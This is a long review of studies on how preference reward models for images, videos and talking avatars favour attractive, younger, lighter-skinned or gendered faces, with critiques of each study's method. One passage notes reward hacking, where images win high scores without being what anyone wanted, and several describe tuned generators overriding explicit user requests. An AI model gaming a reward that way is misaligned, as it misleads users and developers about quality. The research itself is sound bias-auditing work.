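Reward models learn from different people than the ones in this user study, so Mannering and colleagues tested the models separately. They took 100 faces from CelebA-HQ, a dataset with labels for 40 attributes, including "attractive", "young" and "pale skin". They edited one attribute at a time with a diffusion autoencoder, which converts an image into a numerical code and back. Shifting the code in a chosen direction strengthens or weakens an attribute. They edited each face at four random strengths per attribute, producing 16,000 images, and the reward models scored each image with the caption "a photo of a face".

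The table gives the correlation between the strength of each edit and the score. MPS is a fifth reward model, trained on a separate dataset that covers several kinds of preference.

| Reward model | Correlation with the "attractive" edit | Rank among the 40 attributes | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st | Chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
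| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st | Oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st | Pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th | Narrow eyes −0.39, wearing a necklace −0.34 |

A correlation of 0.68 means the strength of the edit accounts for almost half of the variation in HPSv2.1's scores for those images. The attractiveness edit may also make a face younger or thinner, so the table can't show which of these changes raised the score. This hardly matters here, because none of them makes a picture more faithful.

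The researchers also scored the same images with CLIP and the LAION aesthetics predictor. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlations for either. PickScore and HPSv2 both started out as versions of CLIP, so their preference for attractive faces probably came from the preference labels. This is weaker evidence about HPSv3, which started from Qwen2-VL, and ImageReward, which started from BLIP, because the researchers did not test the original versions of those two image-text models.

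The LAION predictor, which Wu and colleagues say learned from human scores of single images, is an exception. Training on human taste evidently doesn't always make attractiveness the strongest influence on scores for faces. But the predictor's training images included ordinary photographs, so the difference doesn't necessarily come from rating images one at a time instead of in pairs.

When a language model wrote a separate caption for each image, the correlation with attractiveness generally fell, and for ImageReward it disappeared. For the other four models, the correlation remained under every type of caption, including an empty one.

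Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward is less biased because its raters' instructions put less weight on taste. The user study makes this plausible, but ImageReward also differs from the others in its starting model, prompts and raters. Its raters also scored each image and looked for faults before ranking, which may have reduced bias more than the wording of the instructions did. To isolate the effect of the instructions, someone would have to collect two sets of labels for the same images under different instructions, then train the same model on each set.

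Another difficulty is that the editing model may produce cleaner images when it makes a face more attractive, if it learned mostly from attractive faces. The researchers therefore tested unedited photographs, focusing on HPSv3 because the other models had learned mainly or entirely from generated images. HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of faces rated for beauty from 1 to 5. This correlation is weaker than in the edited images and corresponds to about 12% of the variation in scores.

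They also ran a LASSO regression, which predicts the score from all the attributes together and drops the less useful ones as a penalty increases. "Attractive" stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, whereas the next attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. Blurriness is one of CelebA's labels, so obvious blur is unlikely to explain the result, but more flattering light or a better camera still could.

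The paper illustrates such a bias with two versions of the same face. Stable Diffusion v1.5, a generator from 2022, produced an attractive version with misshapen irises, odd teeth and overly smooth skin. GPT-Image-2, from 2026, produced an unattractive version with no obvious faults. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all gave the older generator's picture the higher score. PickScore's scores were 20.52 and 20.03, which under its version of the Bradley-Terry formula means that 62% of users would be predicted to choose the faulty picture. The researchers picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

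### Optimising the starting noise

Mannering and colleagues directly tested whether training or tuning with a reward model makes faces more attractive, which a correlation alone cannot show. They used ReNO, a method that adjusts an image's starting noise. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to generators that turn random noise and a prompt into an image in a single step. In each round, the software shifts each number in the noise slightly in the direction calculated to raise the reward model's score. An extra term keeps the noise similar to what the generator normally starts from. Fifty rounds take 20 to 50 seconds.

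Mannering and colleagues ran 20 rounds with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", using HPSv2.1 as the reward model and 5,000 images from each of three generators. A model trained on human judgments of attractiveness scored each face from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. The HPSv2.1 scores also rose, even though the images matched the prompt less well.

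HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account, so the optimisation should also have pushed the images towards what the user asked for. In another case, Eyring and colleagues found that optimising with HPSv2 alone raised one generator's score for matching colours to objects from 0.55 to 0.64 on a standard test. The reward model's aesthetic preferences don't conflict with a request for a red car and a blue house, but they do conflict with a request for an unattractive face, and in this experiment they outweighed the prompt.

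Mannering and colleagues tested only HPSv2.1, whereas ReNO's default setup combines HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP. Eyring and colleagues use this combination partly to prevent reward hacking, in which an image gets a high score without being what anyone wanted. With all four, the colour score reached 0.78. ImageReward and CLIP showed less of a preference for attractive faces in the audit, so the default combination might raise attractiveness less.

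A further test applied 50 rounds of ReNO to 100 PixArt-α images for each of three prompts: an unattractive face, an attractive face, and just a face. Predicted attractiveness rose for all three. A separate classifier labelled 61 of the 300 faces male before and female after, and 3 the reverse. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The classifier labelled every face as white before and after, so this test can't show whether ReNO changes apparent ethnicity.

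Some of the increase in attractiveness may come from fewer faults. Repairing a crooked eye, for example, would raise both the picture's quality score and the face's attractiveness score. Repairs alone seem unlikely to have taken PixArt-α's faces from 0.15 to 0.87, especially when the prompt asked for the opposite. But the researchers could have estimated the effect of repairs by running the same procedure with a reward for technical quality alone.

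### Fine-tuning the generator

ReNO affects only the image being generated, whereas fine-tuning changes every image the generator produces afterwards. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned two generators. For Stable Diffusion v1.5 they used AlignProp, the method in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. AlignProp calculates how each of the generator's parameters affects the score, then adjusts the parameters to raise it. The second generator made only CelebA-style faces, and they fine-tuned it with a similar method, DRaFT, with PickScore as the reward.

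They trained both generators for three passes through the data and produced 5,000 images after each pass. Average predicted attractiveness trended upwards for both, and the faces varied less in attractiveness. Some of the lost variety is an artefact of the measure, because scores can't go above 1 and bunch up near it.

To check for other changes, the researchers generated 1,000 faces with the second generator before and after fine-tuning, using the same starting noise. The faces tended to become younger and more feminine, and faces that the classifier had labelled as non-white often became white. Fine-tuning also improved image quality, as the faces generated afterwards have fewer visible flaws in the examples shown.

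Training of this kind is common. Mannering and colleagues checked the 18 open-weight generators on LMArena's image leaderboard in August 2026 and found that 10 had gone through some form of preference optimisation. Three had not, and the documentation for the other five was inconclusive. The developers of the 10 used different data and reward models, so the faces their generators produce may not have changed in the same way or to the same extent.

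Mannering and colleagues say that none of their experiments isolates attractiveness conclusively, but that together they provide converging evidence. That is fair, but converging evidence is most convincing when each experiment has a different weakness, and several of these have a similar one, which is that picture quality could explain part of the result. The difference could be better photography in the user study and the HPSv3 result, cleaner editing in the audit, and fewer faults in the fine-tuning. A better picture might also make the person in it look more attractive. The ReNO result is the hardest to explain by picture quality.

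### When the user asks for something else

An image generator that is asked for "an unattractive face" and produces an attractive one has not followed the request. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this kind of failure is a general consequence of training image generators on average taste. Their argument covers any picture that deliberately departs from conventional beauty, whether through clashing colours, poor light or an unhappy subject.

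The reward models might just be misreading unusual prompts. One built on CLIP, for example, might miss the "un" in "unattractive". Guo and colleagues' main experiment bears on this. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of everyday photographs so that each requested a few qualities that raters normally mark down. Generators then made one image from each original caption and one from its rewrite, and the reward models had to pick the image that fitted the rewrite better. A large language model, which agreed well with human judges, supplied the correct answers.

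CLIP was right 91% of the time, PickScore 85%, ImageReward 76%, HPSv2.1 57% and HPSv3 38%. CLIP was not trained on preferences, so its result suggests that such captions are not too hard to understand. HPSv3 did worse than chance, so it tended to score the conventional image higher even when the caption described the other one. The captions did not ask for unattractive faces, so the models may still misread the word "unattractive".

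PickScore did well on this test, even though its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with attractiveness in the audit. The two results are compatible because the audit's caption didn't include any description of looks. A reward model can follow an explicit request fairly well and still give attractive faces higher scores when the prompt doesn't specify looks.

Guo and colleagues also tested reward models on closely matched pairs of faces. They generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, trying to change nothing else. Each model had to choose between the happy face and the edited one for a caption describing the negative emotion. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

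| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

The unhappy face was always an edited copy of the original happy face, so damage from editing may have lowered some scores. Editing a neutral face in both directions would have been fairer. Still, BLIP, the model from which ImageReward was trained, performed well on the same images.

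ImageReward's instructions may explain part of the drop. Its raters had to treat images that cause "psychological discomfort" as harmful, and to prioritise harmlessness over matching the prompt in most cases. A frightened face could easily fall under that rule. HPDv2's raters were likewise told to put the more appealing and faithful image ahead of the one that fits the prompt. A reward model trained on such labels may be reproducing the instructions accurately when it scores a more pleasant image above one that fits the prompt better.

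The same thing happens when models generate images. Guo and colleagues tested DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux Dev trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards. They gave it 30 neutral prompts with a slot for an emotion, and used BLIP to score how well each face showed the emotion requested. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces but only 0.27 for angry ones, while Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for both. Flux Krea, a related model, scored 0.60 for happy faces and 0.65 for angry ones. Its developers had trained it on their own team's taste instead of a general standard, so preference optimisation does not have to reduce users' control over the emotion a face shows.

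Guo and colleagues object because they regard an image generator as a tool for carrying out the user's intentions. They accept that it may follow common taste when the user has expressed no wish, but think the majority's taste gives the developer no reason to override a wish the user has expressed. They also worry about "reversed alignment", in which people get used to what the system will produce and stop asking for anything else. This worry is reasonable, but their experiments tested models and did not follow users over time.

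They consider the objection that pleasing most people is a sensible default and that many of the requested qualities are just technical flaws. They answer that a default can allow exceptions, and that only one of their 12 qualities, poor clarity, is arguably a flaw. They add that Google's generator Nano Banana produces both conventional and unconventional images well, so users don't have to choose between them.

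There is a strong case for honouring explicit requests about how a face should look. If an illustrator asks for a plain or haggard character, a more attractive face is a worse answer by any standard except general appeal. The case is weaker when the prompt doesn't mention looks, but bias is then harder for users to notice because they didn't specify looks they can check the picture against. If preference training has made a generator's nurses younger and prettier, someone who asks for a nurse can't tell from one picture.

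## Do preference data and reward models favour particular genders or ethnic groups?

A skew in how a generator depicts people is visible only across many images. Researchers have looked for gender and ethnic skews in raters' choices, in reward models' scores, and in the images and videos that generators produce after tuning. All of this evidence concerns generated or photographed people, not assistants that show a face beside their answers.

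### Which image the raters chose

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender and ethnicity from preference labels to finished videos. They kept the comparisons in HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic that involved one of 42 everyday activities, such as baking, fishing or reading, and used language and vision models to label the people's gender and ethnicity. This left 28,783 comparisons from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic.

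When one image in a pair showed a man and the other a woman, HPDv2 raters preferred the man more often in 18 of the 26 activities that had usable pairs. Pick-a-Pic raters preferred the woman more often in 11 of 18 activities.

These counts are weak evidence. If each activity were a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 out of 26 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 out of 18 about 48% of the time (sign test). Even the difference between the two datasets could be chance (p = 0.07 by Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions).

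The sign test is crude because it gives an activity with a 51% split the same weight as one with a 90% split. Pooling the individual choices would be more sensitive and might reveal a clear preference, but it wouldn't correct for captions that specify gender. If a caption mentions a man baking, a rater who picks the man is just following the instructions, and Cai and colleagues don't mention excluding such captions.

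Their evidence on ethnicity is weaker still. They report that White people make up 43% of the preferred images in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, and call this a strong preference. However, they don't compare these figures with the share of White people in the images that raters saw, so the figures don't demonstrate a preference. If that share was also 43% in HPDv2, raters who ignored ethnicity would have produced the same result. If it was 60%, raters tended to avoid images of White people. A high share is quite possible, since generators often draw White people by default.

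### How reward models score matched images

Reward models are easier to test than raters because researchers can give them any images to score. Cai and colleagues used the generator Flux to make 100 images for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender. The reward models scored these images with captions that didn't mention gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". The table gives the average score for images of men minus the average for images of women, in standard deviations.

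| Model | Men minus women | Change from CLIP | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | | |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | +0.68 | Below 0.001 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.41 |

The three reward models were all trained from CLIP, so their differences from it come from preference training. HPSv2.0, which was trained on HPDv2, shifted strongly towards men. Cai and colleagues think the other two picked up a preference for women from their data, but on average neither differs significantly from CLIP.

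Preference training lowered the scores of White people relative to other groups in HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1, and made no significant difference in PickScore. HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest scores of all seven groups. These results don't fit the idea that raters' preference for White people passed into the models, since that should have raised White people's relative scores.

Abdel Magid and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about HPS. They used three existing collections of matched image sets, one of faces and two of people in jobs and other settings. Within each set, the images differ mainly in race or gender. They paired the images with captions such as "A photo of a friendly person" or "A photo of a doctor", and fitted a regression for each caption:

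score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

Here β₁ and β₂ measure how much the score changes with race and with gender, and β₃ measures how much the gender gap differs between races. If a reward model's scores did not depend on the race or gender of the person pictured, all three would be close to zero. The researchers also ranked the images in each set by score and averaged the ranks for each racial group.

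HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering words such as "dishonest", so they weren't simply associating White faces with compliments. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether a picture shows what its caption describes, ranked White people highest for positive captions but much lower for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people last.

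The reason the two teams disagree about HPS is unclear. One used scenes of everyday activities, while the other used faces and people at work, with captions about character and occupation. They may also have tested different versions of HPS. Average ranks don't show the size of a difference, since a group can consistently rank first by a tiny margin. Abdel Magid and colleagues also acknowledge that the images within a set can differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

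The findings on occupations are easier to interpret. In the collection of faces, about 27 of the 30 captions with the largest gender gaps named an occupation. The gaps tended to follow US employment statistics, with each gender scoring higher for jobs in which it is the majority. The pattern was weaker when the pictures also showed uniforms and workplaces. This makes sense, because a face alone gives a model little except gender to match with the word "nurse". But men also scored higher in many occupations where most workers are women, while women did not score higher in any where most workers are men.

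An older benchmark, *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), measured how evenly models score different groups. It used pictures of people edited to vary features such as age, race and gender, and had models rate how likely each person was to have a given occupation or field of study. By its definition, an unbiased model gives every version the same score. The share of image pairs whose scores differed by less than a set threshold was 31% for PickScore, 41% for ImageReward, 55% for HPSv2.1 and 57% for CLIP.

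The measure has serious flaws, so this is only weak evidence that preference training makes scores less even. PickScore gives images of all kinds widely different scores, so it would exceed a fixed threshold more often even if it were not especially sensitive to race or gender. A model that barely distinguishes between images can also do well. The best result, 84%, came from LLaVA-1.5-7b, a small vision-language model that performed close to chance at choosing the image that matched a caption.

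Chen and colleagues also used two measures of inequality that divide by the average score. Adding ten points to every score would make a model look more equal on both, even though it wouldn't change any choice under the Bradley-Terry formula. None of the three measures shows which group a model favours.

### What tuning did to videos

To test whether a reward model's biases carry over to the videos, Cai and colleagues tuned the same video generator separately with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, then generated videos of the 42 activities with each version. They measured gender using prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender, and ethnicity using prompts that said only "a person".

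The table converts their scores into percentages. This makes a large difference for ethnicity, which they report as a deviation from equal shares. Their published figures add up to 100% only if an equal share is one divided by the number of ethnic groups that appeared in each version's videos, which is a quarter for the original generator and a half after tuning with HPSv2.1. Because this baseline changes, the published scores make White people's share seem to fall sharply with HPSv2.1, when it actually rose.

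| Version of the generator | Share of men | Share of White people |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% | 89% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 96% | 87% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61% | 93% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69% | 88% |

Tuning with HPSv2.0 made a male skew worse, as its scores would suggest. Tuning with the other two reward models greatly reduced the skew, though men remained the majority. The generator drew mostly White people before and after tuning, and their share rose or fell by no more than four points.

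The shift towards women is surprisingly large, given that HPSv2.1 and PickScore preferred women by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Training may have amplified this small preference by repeatedly pushing in the same direction. Or the reward models may have favoured something else that often goes with looking female in generated images. Mannering and colleagues found that both models favour attractive faces, and that optimising for their scores tended to make faces younger and more feminine.

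Results from two publicly released video models show that the reward model is not the only influence. InstructVideo, tuned with HPSv2.0, showed 76% men, compared with 74% for its base model, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.11). T2V-Turbo showed 92% men, compared with 88% for its base model (p = 0.009). Its developers tuned it with HPSv2.1, which cut the share of men to 61% in the other experiment, but they combined that reward model with two models that score how well a video matches its text.

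Tuning also made people look more consistent from frame to frame. Their apparent gender stayed the same throughout 89% of videos before tuning, and between 94% and 98% afterwards. Cai and colleagues worry that smoother videos make a stereotype look more natural and so harder to notice. That seems plausible, though they didn't test it on viewers.

### Optimising single images

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO, the method that adjusts an image's starting noise, to test how each reward model would change a picture of a person. They first tested for sexualisation, using prompts for full-body photos of men and women, many doing ordinary things such as holding a book or eating a pizza. A classifier sorted the images into four levels, and the researchers counted everything above the lowest as sexualised.

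Optimising with PickScore had the largest effect, raising the rate of sexualised images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The classifier may flag women's bodies more readily than men's, but exposed skin, measured separately, also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's labels, is a plausible cause. Its users were anonymous, and earlier research cited in the paper found child sexual abuse material in the dataset.

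In the second test, the researchers checked whether optimisation changes a person's apparent race or gender when the prompt mentions neither. Generators rarely draw, say, a Black female doctor in response to "a photo of a doctor", so the researchers searched for starting noise that would produce one. They made reference images with a fully specified prompt, then adjusted the noise until the vague prompt gave a similar picture. Starting from that noise, they ran ReNO for 100 rounds.

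The researchers classified each picture by comparing it with portraits of real people who had stated their own race and gender. ImageReward and HPS each turned more than 80% of the images of Black people into ones classified as White. Across all non-White groups, the figure was 76% for ImageReward, 89% for HPS and 36% for CLIP. Images of White people nearly always stayed White.

The setup might explain this result instead. The search had pushed the noise to an unusual place, so perhaps any disturbance would return the picture to the generator's usual White doctor. To estimate such effects, Abdel Magid and colleagues included a control objective called Incompression, which they did not train on any data. It divides a picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, as JPEG does, and calculates how much fine detail they contain. The paper describes it in one place as rewarding fine detail and in another as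 rewarding its absence, but neither version uses human judgements about people. Changes that also occur under this objective can't be the result of preference labels. The researchers caution that even this control may favour certain visual features.

Running the optimisation backwards, to lower the score instead of raising it, tended to keep the images non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward more of them became Black. If any disturbance returned the images to a White default, these runs should have done so too. The reward models must therefore account for at least part of the direction of the change.

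The differences between reward models are less certain. ReNO gives each model its own weight, from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS. The weights partly compensate for differences in score scale, but the models may still not have had equal influence on the images. CLIP might have changed more of the people in them to White if its weight had been larger.

### More female or more male?

Some of these experiments made people more female and others made them more male.

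| Reward model | What the researchers optimised | Change in apparent gender |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.0 | Videos of activities | More men |
| HPSv2.1 | Videos of activities | Fewer men |
| HPSv2.1 | Portraits | 61 of 300 faces became female, 3 became male |
| PickScore | Videos of activities | Fewer men |
| PickScore | Portraits | More feminine faces |
| ImageReward | People at work | Over 39% of women became men |
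| CLIP | People at work | Over 26% of women became men |

Differences between the reward models explain much of the disagreement. HPSv2.1 and PickScore shifted people towards looking female in both videos and portraits, while other models produced the shifts towards men. HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1, which were trained on different versions of the data, produced shifts in opposite directions.

The subject matter probably explains some of the rest. The experiment with ImageReward and CLIP used 15 occupations, including firefighter, pilot and CEO, and reward models tend to score men higher for jobs that men mostly do. It also started from women, although the prompt hadn't asked for women. A portrait prompt names no job, so a preference for attractive faces can affect the score more. The last two rows count only women who became men, but the overall balance also depends on how many men became women.

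A fair comparison would run every reward model on the same prompts and starting images. Until someone does that, it would be wrong to say that preference optimisation generally makes people in images more male or more female.

### Captions, skin tone and the LAION predictor

Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected by the LAION aesthetics predictor, which learned from ratings of single images. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.2 billion web images that the predictor had scored. Roughly 625,000 of them scored 6.5 or higher, a common threshold for high quality.

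Captions in this top group mentioned women more often than chance would predict, and men and LGBTQ+ people less often. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions, "gay" in 102 and "non-binary" in none. Taylor and colleagues see this as an automated version of the male gaze in Western art.

That may be right, but captions can't show that the predictor responds to women as such. It gives high scores to realistic portraits in general, and photographs with "woman" in the caption may more often be carefully posed portraits. The ethnic terms are even harder to interpret. Captions that mentioned Asian or African people were more likely to be in the top group than captions that mentioned Europeans. But as Taylor and colleagues point out, people seldom mention that someone in a picture is White. The word "white" can also describe objects, such as a wall, rather than people.

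They also traced who supplied the predictor's training scores. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site, whose members rated them. Another 34% were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active gave 87% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the model's design and the mix of data largely by his own visual judgement. This makes a bias in taste plausible, but knowing who rated the images doesn't establish that other raters would have produced a different result.

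Skin-tone preferences measured on generated faces may not hold for real photographs. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened only the skin in each picture. The LAION predictor clearly favoured darker skin in 54 generated images, but in 210 real photographs it mostly favoured the unedited picture, with a slight lean towards lighter skin. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin in these photographs lowered the score by a similar amount, so the penalty for editing had little to do with skin.

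HPSv2's skin-tone preference also reversed between generated and real faces. When Xu repeatedly picked the version it scored highest out of four, the choices drifted towards darker skin on generated faces and slightly towards lighter skin on real ones. Xu attributes this to how image generators render different skin tones. That can't be the whole explanation, because each comparison was between edited copies of the same picture.

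Skin lightness is only one part of how people perceive ethnicity, and Xu accepts that these results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. But the matched image sets that Abdel Magid and colleagues used were also synthetic, as were Cai and colleagues' Flux images. Both teams' scoring results would be more convincing if they held for photographs too.

### Raters, images or the model underneath

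A skew in a reward model could come from the raters' choices, the images they chose between, or the pretrained model it was built from, so it doesn't prove that the raters were prejudiced.

The images can create a skew even if raters don't care about gender. Suppose a generator draws deformed hands in 30% of its pictures of women and 20% of its pictures of men. Raters always prefer the picture without deformed hands, and choose at random when both or neither have them. The man then wins 24% of pairs outright, the woman wins 14%, and the other 62% are split evenly, so the man wins 55% overall. Gender is much easier for a reward model to detect than a subtly wrong thumb, so the model may learn to score men higher, which would give it a nonzero b for gender even though the raters' b is zero.

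Southeast Asian people are also scarce in the images. They make up 1.4% of the HPDv2 images and 0.2% of the Pick-a-Pic images in Cai and colleagues' ethnicity counts, so a reward model has few examples from which to learn what a good picture of them looks like.

A pretrained model can be skewed before anyone collects a preference label. CLIP has no preference training, yet optimising for its scores turned 36% of non-White people White and over a quarter of women into men. Some of the skew in HPS may therefore come from CLIP. The much higher figure for HPS suggests that preference training added to the skew, although the different weights make this comparison rough. The right comparison for ImageReward would be with BLIP, its starting model, but Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test BLIP.

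HPSv2.0's strong preference for men is a clearer case. CLIP did not have this preference, so it must have come from training on HPDv2, but it is unclear whether the labels or the images were responsible.

Cai and colleagues showed that labels alone can have such an effect. They built two datasets from the same 2.94 million pairs of images, each pair showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. The man always won in one dataset and the woman in the other. They trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from the same version of CLIP, and used each model to tune the video generator separately. One tuned version showed 98% men and the other 65%. Only the labels differed, so only they can explain the gap. But no group of human raters would choose so uniformly, and the experiment doesn't show how much bias HPDv2's raters had.

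Even after preference tuning on labels that always favoured women, the video generator still showed mostly men, because it was skewed towards men from the start. Cai and colleagues checked its video training data, a large collection of captioned videos called WebVid-10M, and found that women slightly outnumbered men in these activities. They suspect that the video generator inherited the skew from the image generator it was built on.

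## Can appearance bias enter the data that train talking avatars?

Developers now use preference labels to train talking avatars as well as image generators. A typical avatar generator takes a portrait and a recording of speech, and produces a video of that person speaking. Appearance bias could get into the labels in several ways, but it is largely unknown whether it does. None of the developers discussed here reports testing whether its labels favour attractive or young-looking faces. An independent audit may exist, but without one, the argument that the labels could be biased rests on how developers collect them and on Mannering and colleagues' finding that reward models for still images favour attractive faces.

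Four papers describe their training labels in some detail. For *FantasyTalking2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people judged about 10,000 videos for natural motion, lip synchronisation and visual quality. *Avatar V* (2026), a technical report from the avatar company HeyGen, describes side-by-side comparisons on likeness to the person, natural expression and synchronisation. The other two papers used plain 3D faces instead of photographic video. For *Facial Expression Generation Aligned with Human Preference for Natural Dyadic Interaction* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), raters scored a listener's reactions for empathy, appropriateness, engagement and naturalness. *FMReward* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences on 65,574 pairs of facial motions.

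| Labels | Who judged, and how | Same within a comparison | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first stage | People, apparently one video at a time | Nothing | Person, voice, setting, rendering, motion |
| Wang and colleagues, second stage | A model trained on the first stage | Portrait and speech | Rendering, motion |
| *Avatar V* | People, two videos side by side | Not stated | At least rendering and motion |
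| Chen and colleagues | People, five reactions to the same speaker | 3D face | Expression, head movement |
| Wu and colleagues | People, two clips side by side | 3D face shape and speech | Facial motion, sometimes head movement |

### Two videos from one portrait

When both videos start from the same portrait, the person's looks can't favour either one, just as no team in the GENEA challenges gains an advantage from the shared avatar. But generators render the same face differently, and one may smooth the skin or sharpen the eyes. An earlier version of one generator made people's lips too red.

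Suppose video A has better motion, by 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and video B has smoother skin, which raises its score with raters by 0.2. A then wins 55% of the time instead of 60%. The distortion is smaller than in the first worked example, where two different faces reduced A's share to 45%, but it would affect every pair that includes a video from B's generator.

Some evidence suggests that rendering can affect which video people prefer, though it comes from product evaluations and not from training labels. For *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Meituan collected 33,051 votes on six generators. Annotators saw two videos made from the same portrait and speech and said which was better. OmniHuman-2.0, a rival product, took 75.3% of the votes against Meituan's own generator, counting each tie as half a vote. In Meituan's examples, OmniHuman-2.0 gave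 faces more contrast and sharper detail than the original portrait. Meituan suggests that this may help explain why annotators preferred OmniHuman-2.0 even though its videos sometimes had exaggerated mouth movements.

Meituan did not test this explanation of its own loss, for example by sharpening its videos and repeating the vote. The annotators were also asked for an overall judgment, so they could fairly count a sharper picture in a video's favour.

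HeyGen's annotators seem to have reacted the opposite way, complaining that excessive skin smoothing and over-enhancement made rival products' videos look less real. Yet HeyGen describes the output of Google's Veo 3.1 as noticeably over-sharpened, and the annotators still gave it an average of 4.76 out of 5 for visual quality, almost the same as HeyGen's own 4.78. Raters may like sharpening and dislike smoothing, or like a little of either and dislike a lot. Each company's account also favors its own product. So b, the appearance term, may not be positive for a more polished face.

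*THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (2025) offers broader but weaker evidence. Human ratings of talking heads correlated at 0.77 with a measure of how well the mouth was rendered and 0.70 with a measure of face quality, but only 0.40 with lip synchronisation. The last figure is very imprecise, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.78, so synchronisation may matter as much as the others. Generators that do well on one measure also tend to do well on others, which makes it hard to tell what the raters were responding to.

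HeyGen's likeness criterion may protect against flattering renderings. If raters have to say which video looks more like the real person, a version with smoother skin or a slimmer jaw is the worse answer. But this only helps with the likeness label, because a rater could mark the flattering version down for likeness and still find its expressions more natural.

HeyGen also pays its annotators bonuses for agreeing with reviewers who audit their work, and reports agreement above 85% on all tasks. The bonuses should discourage carelessness, but not a bias that the reviewers share. An annotator who shares the reviewers' taste in faces might even earn more bonuses than one who ignores looks.

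### Labels for videos of different people

The first stage of Wang and colleagues' data is more exposed to appearance bias. It had about 4,000 real clips and 6,000 videos from four generators. Three annotators chose between two labels for each video on each of the three qualities, and a senior annotator settled any disagreement. The videos showed different people, so if annotators find attractive people's movements more natural, attractive people will get more of the favourable labels, with no second video of the same person to cancel this out.

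Wang and colleagues balanced the data so that favourable and unfavourable labels were equally common, which keeps a model from learning to label everything favourably. Attractive faces could still be more common among the favourable examples.

They then used these labels to train a critic, or reward model, that processes video and sound together. On 1,000 further videos, it matched the human label 92.5% of the time for motion, 86.9% for lip synchronisation and 94.7% for visual quality. Before training, the same model matched the human label between 53% and 63% of the time.

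These results show that the critic reproduces the annotators' judgments well, but not that those judgments were unbiased. The test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, so if annotators favored attractive faces, a critic that learned the same preference would match the test labels better. Some of the accuracy may also come from distinguishing real clips from generated ones, since the test set contained both. A more informative test would change how attractive the speaker looks, keep the motion the same, and check whether the critic's motion score changes.

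### How a critic multiplies the labels

In the second stage, each of the four generators made four videos from every portrait and recording. The critic scored them, and the researchers paired higher-scoring videos with lower-scoring ones. This produced 180,000 pairs for motion, 100,000 for lip synchronisation and 130,000 for visual quality, a total of 41 pairs for every video that people had labelled.

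Any bias the critic has learned is in all 410,000 pairs. Both videos in a pair show the same person, so the critic can't favor one person over another, but a preference it learned from comparing different people could still affect which video it favors. If videos of smooth-skinned people got better labels in the first stage, the critic may give a higher motion score to whichever video smooths the skin. Nobody has shown that this critic does so, but the bias in reward models for still images makes it plausible.

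A critic can also strengthen a bias that is in the human labels. Suppose again that smoother skin is worth 0.2 to raters, and that the difference in motion quality between two videos varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Individual raters would choose the smoother video about 55% of the time. A critic that had learned their preferences perfectly and always picked the higher-scoring video would choose it 66% of the time.

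The reason is that people are inconsistent. When a rater sees two videos as nearly equal, the choice is close to random, which dilutes the effect of the skin. The critic always picks the video it scores higher, so a slight advantage decides every close pair. This consistency also makes critics useful. In this example, the critic would pick the video with better motion 84% of the time, compared with 59% for a single rater. The critic's labels are therefore much more accurate overall but also more biased. Dropping pairs with nearly equal scores would reduce the bias, because those are the pairs that a small appearance advantage can decide.

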